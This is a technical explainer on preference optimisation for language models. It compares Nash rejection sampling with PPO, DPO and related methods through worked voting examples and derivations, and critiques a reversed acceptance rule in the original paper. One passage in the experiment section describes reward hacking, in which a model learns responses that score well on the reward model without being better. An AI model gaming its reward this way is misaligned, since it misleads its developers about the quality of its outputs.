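# Nash rejection sampling compared with DPO, best-of-n sampling and other preference optimisation methods

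## Preference data and the different targets it allows

Preference optimisation is the stage of a language model's training that uses people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers use these judgements because people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can explain what makes it good. The best-known family of methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns the judgements into a numerical score and trains the model to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims for the same result without a separate scoring model. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged, draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) drops the score and trains the model to win comparisons against a fixed opponent.

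Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) introduced Nash rejection sampling (Nash-RS) in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. The method trains a model towards the equilibrium of a game between two language models, in which each model's payoff is the chance that people prefer its answer to the other's.

All of these methods can start from the same record of comparisons, but they may produce different models even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. The policy that a method would reach under those ideal conditions is called its solution concept. The methods' solution concepts differ when annotators disagree with one another.

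### From comparisons to a preference function

To collect preference data, developers have a model generate two responses, y and y', to a prompt x, and an annotator picks one. The dataset stores the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. Some developers, including OpenAI, have had labellers rank several responses to each prompt, which gives a pairwise choice for every two responses in the ranking.

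Because annotators differ, researchers treat each choice as a draw from a population. The preference function P(y ≻ y') is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers y to y' for the given prompt. Ignoring ties, P(y ≻ y') and P(y' ≻ y) add up to one, and a response compared with itself counts as one half. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a neural network to estimate this function directly. The network takes both responses as input and returns the probability that a person would choose the first.

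The preference function measures what proportion of people prefer one response to another, but not how strongly they prefer it. A value of 0.5 could come from an indifferent population or from one split evenly between two camps with strong views, and a method that uses only the preference function cannot distinguish the two. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that one comparison per annotator is not enough to distinguish these cases, but that two are enough under mild conditions.

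A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Its policy π is the probability distribution over its responses to a prompt. A mixed policy gives positive probability to more than one response. The preference function extends from responses to policies by averaging, so P(π ≻ π') is the probability that an annotator prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π'.

### Scores, and the assumption behind them

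Most methods do not work with the preference function as it stands. They assume that each response has a score r(y) and that the scores determine the choices. The usual form of this assumption is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Annotators split evenly between two responses with equal scores. A lead of 0.2 corresponds to a 55% majority and a lead of 1 to a 73% majority. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it.

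To fit the scores, developers train a network, called the reward model, to maximise the probability of the recorded choices. Each comparison in which an annotator chose y⁺ over y⁻ adds −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)) to the training loss, and this term shrinks as the score of y⁺ rises relative to that of y⁻. Scoring responses requires fewer values than storing a preference for every pair, since a hundred responses form 4,950 pairs but need only a hundred scores. The trained network can also score responses that no annotator has seen.

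Bradley–Terry gives each response a single score, so the preferences it predicts are always transitive. If y₁ outscores y₂ and y₂ outscores y₃, the model predicts that a majority prefers y₁ to y₃, whether or not one does. Bradley–Terry also fixes the size of that majority, because the odds multiply along the chain. If the odds are 2 to 1 for y₁ over y₂ and 3 to 1 for y₂ over y₃, they must be 6 to 1 for y₁ over y₃. A population's majority preferences can be transitive even when its odds don't multiply in this way.

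### Staying near the starting model

Training begins from a reference policy π_ref, the model as it was before preference training, and most methods charge the trained policy for moving away from it. The usual charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where the sum runs over all responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π concentrates on responses that π_ref rarely gives. Munos and colleagues offer two reasons for the penalty. A learned preference model is most accurate on the kind of responses that it saw in training, which often came from the reference policy, and developers may also want to stay close to a model that they already know to be safe.

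In standard RLHF, the trained policy maximises its expected score minus τ times its KL divergence from the reference policy. Papers on DPO call the KL strength β instead of τ. The smaller τ is, the further even a slight difference in score can move the policy from the reference.

Policy-gradient training is the standard method for this maximisation. The model generates responses, each response receives a score, and an update raises the probability of responses that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most familiar version, estimates the expected score with a second network and limits how much each update can change the policy.

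### Twenty annotators and three responses

A small example shows how the methods differ. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and twenty annotators rank them from best to worst.

| Ranking | Annotators |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 |
| B, C, A | 6 |
| C, A, B | 6 |
| A, C, B | 2 |
| B, A, C | 1 |
| C, B, A | 1 |

The preference function P(A ≻ B) is the share of annotators who prefer A to B. Twelve of the 20 annotators put A above B (the first, third and fourth rows), so P(A ≻ B) = 0.60. Eleven put B above C, so P(B ≻ C) = 0.55, and thirteen put C above A, so P(C ≻ A) = 0.65. Each entry in the table below is the share who prefer the row's response to the column's.

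| | A | B | C | Average against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.475 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.475 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B, 55% prefer B to C and 65% prefer C to A. This preference cycle, known as Condorcet's paradox, can arise even when every annotator ranks the three options consistently. How often real preference data contain such cycles is an empirical question. No set of scores can reproduce the cycle, since A would have to outscore B, B outscore C and C outscore A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of 1.5 to 1 for A over B and 1.22 to 1 for B over C imply that about 65% of annotators prefer A to C, but only 35% do.

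Voting theory has two classical definitions of the best response. The Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. There can be at most one, because two such responses would each have to beat the other, and in this example there is none. The Borda winner is the response with the highest average win rate against the others. Here it is C, which averages 0.55 because it beats A by a large margin, although a majority of 55% prefers B to C.

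The two answers can also differ without a cycle. Liu and colleagues give an example with five labellers, where two rank the responses y₁, y₂, y₃ and three rank them y₃, y₁, y₂. The Condorcet winner is y₃, since three of the five prefer it to either alternative. But all five prefer y₁ to y₂, so y₁ has a higher average win rate than y₃, 0.7 against 0.6. A Condorcet winner can also exist alongside a cycle, as in another of their examples, where three responses form a cycle and a fourth narrowly beats each of them.

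The Borda winner matters for language models because reward models give it the highest score by default. Halpern and colleagues show that a Bradley–Terry model with unlimited comparisons, free to give each response whatever score fits best, ranks responses exactly by their average win rates. Those averages are over the responses included in the comparisons, so the ranking depends on how developers collected the data. If B made up 60% of the comparison responses, with A and C at 20% each, and a response compared with itself counted as a tie, A would average 0.53, C 0.50 and B 0.49. The Borda winner would change from C to A even though the preference function stayed the same.

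### The preference game

A third answer comes from game theory. Two players each choose a policy, π and π', without seeing the other's choice. Each policy produces a response, and an annotator picks between them. The first player's payoff is P(π ≻ π') and the second player's is P(π' ≻ π), so the payoffs always add up to one. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own policy.

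The value of the game, meaning the payoff the first player gets when both play as well as possible, is one half. Any policy scores exactly one half against itself, because P(π ≻ π) + P(π ≻ π) = 1. The second player can therefore hold the payoff to one half by copying the first player's policy, so no policy can guarantee the first player more. Similarly, the first player can copy the second, so no policy of the second player can hold the first below one half. Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that in such games, if mixed policies are allowed, the most the first player can guarantee equals the least to which the second can hold them. Both numbers must therefore be one half.

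It follows that some policy scores at least one half against every opponent. This is the Nash policy:

π* = the policy that maximises, over π, the minimum over π' of P(π ≻ π').

The idea behind the Nash policy is older than language models and has several names. Social choice theorists, who study how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, call it a maximal lottery, a concept that Kreweras introduced and Fishburn developed in 1984. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, call it a von Neumann winner and describe it as an extension of the Condorcet winner that always exists. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) also treats the three names as referring to one concept. When a Condorcet winner exists and there are no ties, the Nash policy gives that response every time, but otherwise it has to mix several responses.

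### The Nash policy of the example

In the example no single response can be the equilibrium, since each one loses to another. Write a, b and c for the probabilities that the Nash policy gives to A, B and C, and suppose for the moment that all three are positive. No response can score above one half against the Nash policy, or an opponent would simply play that response. The Nash policy also scores exactly one half against itself, and that score is the average of the three responses' scores, weighted by a, b and c. If none is above one half and their average is one half, all three must equal one half:

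- A: 0.50a + 0.60b + 0.35c = 0.50
- B: 0.40a + 0.50b + 0.55c = 0.50
- C: 0.65a + 0.45b + 0.50c = 0.50

Since a + b + c = 1, subtracting half that sum from each line leaves 0.10b = 0.15c, 0.05c = 0.10a and 0.15a = 0.05b. So c = 2a and b = 3a, which gives a = 1/6, b = 1/2 and c = 1/3.

Against this policy, A scores 0.083 + 0.300 + 0.117 = 0.500, B scores 0.067 + 0.250 + 0.183 = 0.500, and C scores 0.108 + 0.225 + 0.167 = 0.500. Every policy is a mixture of A, B and C, so every policy also scores exactly one half against it. Liu and colleagues show that a three-response cycle always has a single equilibrium of this kind, which includes all three responses.

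B gets half of the probability even though it ties for the lowest average win rate. The equations make each response's share proportional to the winning margin between the other two, measured as the excess over one half. C beats A by the widest margin, 0.15, so B gets the largest share. Only A beats B, and A is risky to play because it loses so heavily to C.

Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, measure a policy's distance from equilibrium with the duality gap, which is the highest score any opponent can get against the policy minus the lowest score the policy can get against any opponent. In this game, the gap equals twice the strongest opponent's score, minus one.

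| Policy | Strongest opponent | Opponent's score | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | C | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Always B | A | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Always C | B | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Each a third of the time | C | 0.533 | 0.067 |
| Nash policy | any | 0.50 | 0 |

The fourth row is also the reference policy in this example, because the model gives each response a third of the time before preference training. By this measure, training that model to always give the Borda winner moves it further from equilibrium.

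In this example, no policy beats the Nash policy on average, but the Nash policy doesn't beat any other policy either. A policy that always gives C would beat the reference policy 53.3% of the time. A developer who wants to improve on a known model therefore has some reason to prefer C, while one who worries that most people would rather have had a different answer has a reason to prefer the Nash policy's mixture of answers. There is no literal opponent when someone asks a chatbot a question, so whether the Nash policy is the right target depends on whether average or worst-case comparisons better express what "preferred" should mean.

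Advocates of mixing also argue that it represents opinion better. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) objects that always choosing the Borda winner hides the lack of consensus in a cycle. The Nash policy reflects that lack of consensus better, but it does not represent opinion proportionally. Of the twenty annotators, six (30%) rank A first, seven (35%) rank B first and seven (35%) rank C first, while the Nash policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 17%, 50% and 33%.

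A firmer argument for the Nash policy is that it is less sensitive to small changes in the mix of annotators. Munos and colleagues describe three types of annotator in nearly equal numbers whose combined preferences form a cycle. Maximising a Bradley–Terry reward gives all of the probability to one response when the first type is slightly rarer than the others, and to a different response when it is slightly more common. The Nash policy changes smoothly between the two cases and gives each response a probability close to one third.

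In practice the KL penalty enters the game as well. Each player pays τ times the divergence of their own policy from the reference:

P_τ(π ≻ π') = P(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π' ‖ π_ref).

The copying argument still works because identical policies incur identical penalties, so the value remains one half. The penalised game has exactly one equilibrium, the regularised Nash policy. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it with the quantal response equilibrium, a standard model of players who favour better options without always taking the best one. In the example, the regularised policy approaches the reference policy (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) as τ grows and the Nash policy (1/6, 1/2, 1/3) as τ shrinks to zero.

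With three responses, the equilibrium can be found by hand. With a few hundred, a linear program can find it by maximising v subject to the policy scoring at least v against every response on the list. A language model has far too many possible responses to list, so every practical method has to work from samples, and some need many more samples and comparisons than others. For each method, we therefore need to know which policy it aims at, whether that policy is mixed, and how many samples and comparisons it needs to get there.

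## Nash rejection sampling

Training two language models against each other is difficult because each one's best strategy changes whenever the other model changes. Nash-RS doesn't need to train a second model. A short formula describes the strongest opponent for any given policy, and Nash-RS can simulate that opponent by drawing responses from the reference policy and discarding some of them.

Liu and colleagues described the method in the first version of their paper, in March 2025. They named it after rejection sampling, a standard statistical technique for drawing samples from one distribution using another. Developers also use "rejection sampling" to mean a different procedure, in which they generate several responses and keep the best.

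### Solving for the opponent

The regularised Nash policy solves this max-min problem:

maximise over π the minimum over π' of P(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π' ‖ π_ref).

Start with the minimisation and hold π fixed. The middle term doesn't involve π', so the opponent can ignore it. Written as a sum over the opponent's responses, the rest is

Σ π'(y') [ P(π ≻ y') + τ log(π'(y') / π_ref(y')) ].

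The first term, π's win rate against y', favours responses that π seldom beats, and the second keeps the opponent near the reference policy.

The best compromise between the two is the policy

ν(y') = π_ref(y') exp(−P(π ≻ y') / τ) / W(π), where W(π) = Σ π_ref(y') exp(−P(π ≻ y') / τ).

W(π) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see that ν is the minimiser, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives P(π ≻ y') = −τ log(ν(y') / π_ref(y')) − τ log W(π). Putting this into the sum cancels the reference policy and leaves

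τ KL(π' ‖ ν) − τ log W(π).

The divergence is smallest, at zero, when π' equals ν. The opponent therefore does best by playing ν, and the minimum is −τ log W(π).

Physicists and statisticians call a distribution of this form a Gibbs distribution. It reweights the reference policy towards the responses that π is least likely to beat. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) derives the same formula for a game in which the preference probabilities are themselves uncertain. Its proof also shows that the opponent ν never rules out a response that the reference policy can produce. Since P(π ≻ y') lies between zero and one, ν gives every response at least e^(−1/τ) times its reference probability.

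Restoring the term that the opponent ignored, the lowest payoff that π can receive is

τ [ Z(π) − KL(π ‖ π_ref) ], where Z(π) = −log W(π).

The outer player only has to maximise the expression in brackets, so the game reduces to a single maximisation with the same solution.

### The policy reward

Liu and colleagues call Z the policy reward. Z is a property of the whole policy. Unlike the expected score in standard RLHF, it is not an average of values assigned to single responses, so it can accommodate a preference cycle.

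The policy reward multiplied by τ acts as a soft minimum of the policy's win rates against the reference policy's possible responses. It is close to the average win rate when τ is large and close to the lowest when τ is small. The KL strength τ therefore sets both the penalty for moving away from the reference policy and how much the reward depends on the responses the policy does worst against.

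The twenty-annotator example shows both effects. The table below uses τ = 0.1.

| Policy (A, B, C) | τZ | τ KL | Lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.4971 | 0 | 0.4971 |
| Always C | 0.5044 | 0.1099 | 0.3945 |
| Nash policy (1/6, 1/2, 1/3) | 0.5000 | 0.0087 | 0.4913 |
| Regularised Nash policy (0.25, 0.33, 0.42) | 0.5022 | 0.0022 | 0.5000 |

Only the regularised Nash policy reaches one half, the value of the game. The policy that always gives C has the highest policy reward in the table, even though a majority prefers B to C, because at this τ the opponent would incur too large a penalty by playing B every time. As τ shrinks, the soft minimum for always giving C falls towards 0.45, its win rate against B, while the Nash policy's soft minimum stays at 0.5.

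Liu and colleagues use Hölder's inequality to prove that Z(π) − KL(π ‖ π_ref) is also a concave function of the policy. Its value at a mixture of two policies is at least the corresponding weighted average of their values, so a hill-climbing method can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't the global one. This gives a second proof that the regularised game has a single equilibrium, which Munos and colleagues had shown earlier. Concavity holds when training can adjust each response's probability freely, but it isn't guaranteed as a function of a language model's weights, which affect the probabilities of all its responses at once.

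Another attraction is that near-unanimous preferences don't produce extreme rewards. If there are only two responses and annotators prefer the first by 99 to 1, the gap between their Bradley–Terry scores is log 99, or about 4.6. At 9,999 to 1, it doubles to 9.2. With τ = 1 and a reference policy that gives both responses equally often, the gap in policy reward between always giving the first response and always giving the second is 0.49 at 99 to 1 and 0.50 at 9,999 to 1. Liu and colleagues plot such comparisons for several settings and describe their reward as more stable than the Bradley–Terry reward.

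### From the policy reward to PPO

PPO needs a number for each response, and Z gives only a number for the whole policy. Using Z directly in place of a response's score would bias the updates, because Z is not an expected score. The solution is to ask how Z changes when the policy gives a little more probability to a response y. Differentiating −log W(π) gives

r'(y) = P(y ≻ ν) / τ.

Liu and colleagues call this the implicit reward. It is the probability that an annotator prefers y to a response from the worst-case opponent ν, divided by the KL strength. Changing the policy also changes ν, but this has no first-order effect on Z because ν minimises the payoff, and small moves away from a minimum barely change the payoff.

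The implicit reward replaces the reward model's score in PPO, which is otherwise unchanged. Unlike that score, the implicit reward of a given response changes during training because ν depends on the current policy.

Using P(y ≻ ν) / τ as the reward with a KL coefficient of one gives the same policy as using P(y ≻ ν) with a coefficient of τ. Combining the divided reward with a coefficient of τ would weaken the penalty twice.

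The first update in the example shows how the opponent affects training. Training starts at the reference policy. C does best against that policy, so the worst-case opponent at τ = 0.1 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.27, 0.27 and 0.45. Against this opponent, A wins 46.0% of comparisons, B 49.5% and C 52.7%, for an average of 49.4%. The update raises C's probability, lowers A's and barely changes B's. Against the reference policy, A and B would each win 48.3%, and the update would lower both equally. B does better in Nash-RS because the opponent gives C more often, and B beats C.

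At the end of training, the opponent and the policy are the same. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* describes the regularised equilibrium as a fixed point at which both players use the same policy. The formula for ν confirms this here, since the worst-case opponent of (0.25, 0.33, 0.42) is also (0.25, 0.33, 0.42). Other Nash methods use different opponents during training. Online-IPO uses the model's own current responses, and Nash-MD uses a blend of the current and reference policies.

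Liu and colleagues present Nash-RS as the first "single-loop" method for this problem. They classify the others as double-loop because those methods solve a problem against one opponent, then replace the opponent and solve a new one, whereas Nash-RS maximises one fixed function throughout. This mathematical distinction is real, but the practical difference is smaller. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats Online-IPO as an ordinary policy-gradient method in self-play and proves that its latest policy converges with high probability, although the same analysis points to possible instability. Nash-RS also has an inner loop, which draws samples until it has enough of them.

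Their comparison also lists Nash-MD as failing to reach the Nash solution. Munos and colleagues prove that it does reach that solution in the tabular case, where the algorithm stores each response's probability separately, so the entry can be correct only for versions outside that case.

### The sampling procedure

Computing the implicit reward exactly would require summing over every possible response, so Nash-RS estimates it from samples, using two batch sizes, B₁ and B₂. For each prompt, it imitates the worst-case opponent as follows.

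1. Draw B₁ responses from the current policy.
2. Draw a candidate y' from the reference policy.
3. Use the preference model to find the probability that an annotator prefers each of the B₁ responses to y', and average the results. This average estimates P(π ≻ y').
4. Draw a random number u between zero and one, and use it with the average to accept or reject the candidate.
5. Repeat from step 2 until B₂ candidates have passed.

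A second procedure then scores a response y from the policy. It compares y with each of the B₂ accepted candidates, averages the probabilities that an annotator prefers y, divides the average by τ, and passes the result to PPO.

Step 3 works only if B₁ is large enough. With B₁ = 1, the test compares every candidate with a single response, so the opponent replies to that response rather than to the policy. Suppose the policy is (0.25, 0.33, 0.42), τ is 0.1 and the single response is A. The accepted candidates will then be C 77% of the time. Averaged over all the responses the policy might draw, the opponent's mixture is (0.28, 0.33, 0.39), but it should match the policy. The error is modest here, but drawing more candidates cannot remove it.

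### The acceptance rule

Step 4 contains what appears to be a mistake, which a short calculation from the definitions brings out. In ordinary rejection sampling, a program that wants samples from f but can draw only from g finds a constant c such that f never exceeds c times g. It then accepts each draw from g with probability f / (c g). In Nash-RS, f is the worst-case opponent ν, g is the reference policy and c is 1 / W(π). The acceptance probability should therefore be

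exp(−P(π ≻ y') / τ).

To accept with that probability, the program should keep the candidate when u ≤ exp(−P(π ≻ y') / τ), or equivalently when P(π ≻ y') ≤ −τ log u. Liu and colleagues print the inequality reversed, as P(π ≻ y') ≥ −τ log u, which accepts with probability 1 − exp(−P(π ≻ y') / τ).

The direction matters because a worst-case opponent should consist of responses the policy has trouble beating. The correct rule is most likely to accept those responses, while the printed rule is most likely to accept the ones the policy beats most easily.

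In the example at τ = 0.1, the regularised Nash policy is (0.25, 0.33, 0.42). It beats A 53.1% of the time, B 50.4% and C 47.9%. The correct rule accepts A with probability 0.50%, B with 0.65% and C with 0.83%. On average it accepts 0.66% of candidates, or about one draw in 150. The printed rule accepts each response more than 99% of the time, so the opponent it produces is nearly identical to the reference policy.

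If the opponent is always the reference policy, training instead maximises the policy's average win rate against that fixed model, minus the KL penalty. The next table shows the policy that each rule produces in the example, assuming perfect optimisation and accurate estimates of P(π ≻ y').

| τ | Draws per sample, correct rule | Policy reached, correct rule | Policy reached, printed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
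| 1 | 1.6 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.34) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.34) |
| 0.1 | 150 | (0.25, 0.33, 0.42) | (0.27, 0.27, 0.45) |
| 0.01 | 6 × 10²¹ | (0.16, 0.47, 0.37) | (0.007, 0.007, 0.987) |

When the penalty is strong, the two rules give similar policies because both stay near the reference. As the penalty weakens, the correct rule approaches the Nash policy, while the printed rule approaches always giving C, the Borda winner. With the printed rule, an algorithm designed to find the Nash policy would then return the answer that Nash methods are supposed to improve on.

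A smaller τ makes sampling less efficient, not more efficient as Liu and colleagues state. They also write that the acceptance probability is at least 1 − exp(−1 / (2τ)) once the policy beats the reference at least half the time. Both claims fit the printed rule, but the bound is not quite right even for that rule, because 1 − exp(−P / τ) is a concave function of P. A policy that beats some candidates easily and loses to others can therefore have a lower acceptance rate than its average win rate implies.

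For the correct rule, the expected number of draws per sample is exactly 1 / W(π), which equals exp(Z(π)). When the policy and the candidates are evenly matched, this is about exp(1 / (2τ)), so halving τ squares the number of draws. Successful training raises Z, so it also increases the number of draws. With B₁ = B₂ = 8 and τ = 0.1, the program would need roughly 1,200 reference responses and 9,700 calls to the preference model for every prompt.

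The reversed inequality is probably more than a slip in one line of pseudocode, because the paper's general description of rejection sampling has the same reversal and its efficiency claim depends on it. The code may still differ from the printed pseudocode, so the pseudocode alone is not enough to establish which rule the experiment used. Liu and colleagues released the code on GitHub as Nash_RS.

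### A cheaper way to imitate the opponent

Rejection sampling is wasteful here because it throws away nearly every response that it generates. Reweighting keeps them all. The program draws m candidates from the reference policy, gives each the weight

w_j = exp(−P(π ≻ y_j') / τ),

and estimates the implicit reward as the weighted average of P(y ≻ y_j'), divided by τ. Statisticians call this self-normalised importance sampling. It has a small bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/m, and it aims at the same opponent as the correct acceptance rule.

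In the example at τ = 0.1, the weights for A, B and C are 0.0050, 0.0065 and 0.0083. Rejection sampling accepts so few draws because these weights are all tiny. A weighted average depends only on their ratios, and the weights are close to one another. By the usual measure of effective sample size, a hundred reweighted draws are equivalent to about 96 independent samples from the worst-case opponent. The correct acceptance rule would keep, on average, fewer than one of the hundred.

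Rejection sampling could also accept more draws with a tighter constant. The acceptance rule allows for a candidate that the policy never beats, but the example has no such candidate. The policy beats every candidate at least 47.9% of the time, and subtracting that figure from P(π ≻ y') before taking the exponential would raise the acceptance rate to 79%. With a language model, nobody knows the lowest win rate in advance, so reweighting is simpler.

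Reweighting has limits too, because real responses to a prompt can differ far more in quality than A, B and C do. At τ = 0.1, a candidate that the policy beats 20% of the time has about 400 times the weight of one that it beats 80% of the time. A few strong candidates may then dominate the average, and if the reference policy rarely produces them, a small batch will miss them. Still, the program can score every policy response to a prompt with the same weighted batch, because the worst-case opponent doesn't depend on which response is being scored.

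### The experiment

Liu and colleagues used Nash-RS to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta model with about a billion parameters that had already been trained to follow instructions. They trained it for one pass over 2,048 prompts from a public collection and tested it on another 512. For comparison, they trained the same base model with PPO and Online-IPO. They used four A800 graphics processors and attribute the small training set to limited computing resources.

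No open preference model was available, so the experiments used one built from a public reward model with eight billion parameters. The Bradley–Terry formula converted the reward model's scores for two responses into a preference probability. The same reward model also scored responses in the evaluation, where one language model beat another on a prompt if its response received the higher score.

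All three methods raised the mean reward on the test prompts, from −0.386 for the base model to −0.148 with Online-IPO, −0.124 with PPO and −0.100 with Nash-RS. The head-to-head results for Nash-RS follow, converted from percentages into counts of prompts.

| Nash-RS against | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 310 | 200 | 2 | 60.55% |
| PPO | 251 | 260 | 1 | 49.02% |
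| Online-IPO | 265 | 247 | 0 | 51.76% |

(The caption of the original table swaps rows and columns, which would have Nash-RS losing to the base model. The paper's text and the mean rewards both show that it won.)

With 512 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near one half is about 2.2 percentage points. Nash-RS's win rate against the base model is above one half by far more than that. Its win rates against PPO and Online-IPO are within one standard error of one half, so the experiment doesn't show that Nash-RS is better or worse than either. PPO and Online-IPO had win rates of 57.4% and 59.8% against the base model, close to Nash-RS's win rate. Nash-RS had the highest mean reward but won slightly fewer than half of its comparisons with PPO, which can happen when a model wins by larger margins than it loses by.

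Nash-RS and Online-IPO also used a learning rate ten times that of PPO, for both the language model and the network that estimates expected reward, so PPO may have had less chance to improve in only one pass over 2,048 prompts. The KL coefficient was 0.15 for the two Nash methods and 0.01 for PPO, but the rewards were on different scales, so the coefficients don't show which method had the stronger penalty in effect.

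A more basic limitation is that the experiment used Bradley–Terry preferences. These cannot contain a cycle, so the response with the highest score is always the Condorcet winner. Without a KL penalty, the Nash policy would therefore be the same as a policy trained to maximise the score. The experiment shows that the Nash-RS training procedure can improve a small model, but it couldn't show that the method handles preferences that no score can represent, which is what Liu and colleagues designed it to do. They acknowledge that a true preference model might suit the algorithm better and leave that to future work.

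For the same reason, it is impossible to tell from the results which acceptance rule the program used. Under Bradley–Terry preferences, a response with a higher score does better against every opponent, so training against the worst-case opponent and training against the reference policy both push the model towards high scores. The experiment also used B₁ = B₂ = 1, the smallest possible batches. If τ was 0.15, the correct rule would have accepted about one in 28 candidates that were evenly matched with the policy's response. The printed rule would have accepted 96% of those candidates, but only about half of those with a 90% chance of beating the policy's response, so it would have trained the model against a slightly weakened version of the reference policy.

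The same reward model supplied the training signal and judged the results, so the gains measure how well each method learned to score highly on that model. Human annotators might not agree with its scores. Reward hacking occurs when a model learns to produce responses that score well without being better. Liu and colleagues suggest that a reward computed over many responses might reduce reward hacking, but they did not test this hypothesis. They also did not compare Nash-RS with DPO, best-of-n sampling or Nash-MD.

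### What became of the algorithm

The Annals of Statistics, a leading statistics journal, published the paper in 2026 (volume 54, issue 4). The accepted version contains the theorems on preference cycles and mixed policies, their proofs and a simulation study, but no section on the policy reward or the Nash-RS algorithm. When Liu and colleagues presented the work at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, their abstract also covered only the theorems.

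Their follow-up, *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025), studies games whose payoff is a function of the preference probability rather than the probability itself, and examines which functions still lead to a mixed policy when there is no Condorcet winner.

As of December 2026, no other group appears to have published a test of Nash-RS or used it to train a larger model, so the published evidence for the algorithm is the 2025 experiment on a one-billion-parameter model. The derivation is more secure, because the formula for the worst-case opponent and the single maximisation that follows from it don't depend on the acceptance rule. A developer trying the method could keep both and replace the rejection step with reweighting.

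## PPO with a reward model, and DPO

Nash-RS has to recompute its reward throughout training because the worst-case opponent changes with the policy. PPO with a reward model and DPO avoid this by assuming that every response has one fixed score. Developers who use PPO first fit a reward model to the recorded comparisons, while DPO trains the language model on them directly. In theory, both methods lead to the same policy.

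### The optimum they share

Suppose the reward model gives response y the score r(y). Standard RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The solution comes from the same rearrangement that produced the worst-case opponent in Nash-RS. Define a policy

π_r(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y) / τ) / N, where N = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y) / τ).

N is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = τ log(π_r(y) / π_ref(y)) + τ log N, and putting this into the objective leaves

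τ log N − τ KL(π ‖ π_r).

As before, the best policy makes the divergence zero. Here that policy is π_r, the reference policy with each response reweighted by exp(r(y) / τ). If one response scores a point more than another, the reweighting multiplies its odds relative to the other by about 2.7 at τ = 1 and about 22,000 at τ = 0.1.

Nobody can compute π_r directly for a language model, because N is a sum over every possible response. PPO approaches π_r by trial and error, scoring each response the model generates as r(y) − τ log(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

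### How DPO removes the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the same formula in reverse. If a reward determines its best policy, then a policy also reveals the reward for which it is best:

r(y) = τ log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + τ log N.

N is still unknown, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences between scores. Write r̂(y) = τ log(π(y) / π_ref(y)). Then N cancels, and the predicted preference is

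P(y ≻ y') = σ(r̂(y) − r̂(y')).

Papers on DPO call r̂ the implicit reward. It measures how much more likely a response has become since training began. In Nash-RS, the same name refers to an unrelated quantity, so "log-ratio reward" is a safer name for r̂.

The DPO loss is the ordinary reward-model loss with r̂ in place of a separate network's score. Each comparison in which an annotator chose y⁺ over y⁻ adds

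−log σ( τ log(π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)) − τ log(π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻)) ).

Computing this takes four numbers, namely the probabilities that the current model and the reference model give to the two responses. The gradient of the loss is

−τ σ(r̂(y⁻) − r̂(y⁺)) [ ∇log π(y⁺) − ∇log π(y⁻) ].

A training step moves against this gradient, so the bracket raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the change is scaled by the factor in front of the bracket, which is τ times the probability of the wrong choice under the model's own log-ratio rewards. Before training, every r̂ is zero, so that probability is one half. Once the chosen response's r̂ is higher by 3, the probability is about 0.05 and the pair has little further effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

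If the policy can take any form, fitting r̂ to the comparisons is the same problem as fitting a reward model to them. DPO then reaches π_r in one step instead of two. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) therefore treats DPO and PPO with a reward model as equivalent when it bounds how much average satisfaction each can lose.

### What the fitted reward measures when annotators differ

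Both methods therefore depend on which scores the comparisons produce. Suppose developers form each pair by drawing two responses independently from the same pool. With unlimited comparisons and a free choice of score for each response, the training loss is lowest when, for every response y,

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y ≻ z),

where z is a response drawn from the pool. The right side is y's average win rate. The left side rises with r(y), so a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher score. This is why the fitted reward ranks responses in the Borda order.

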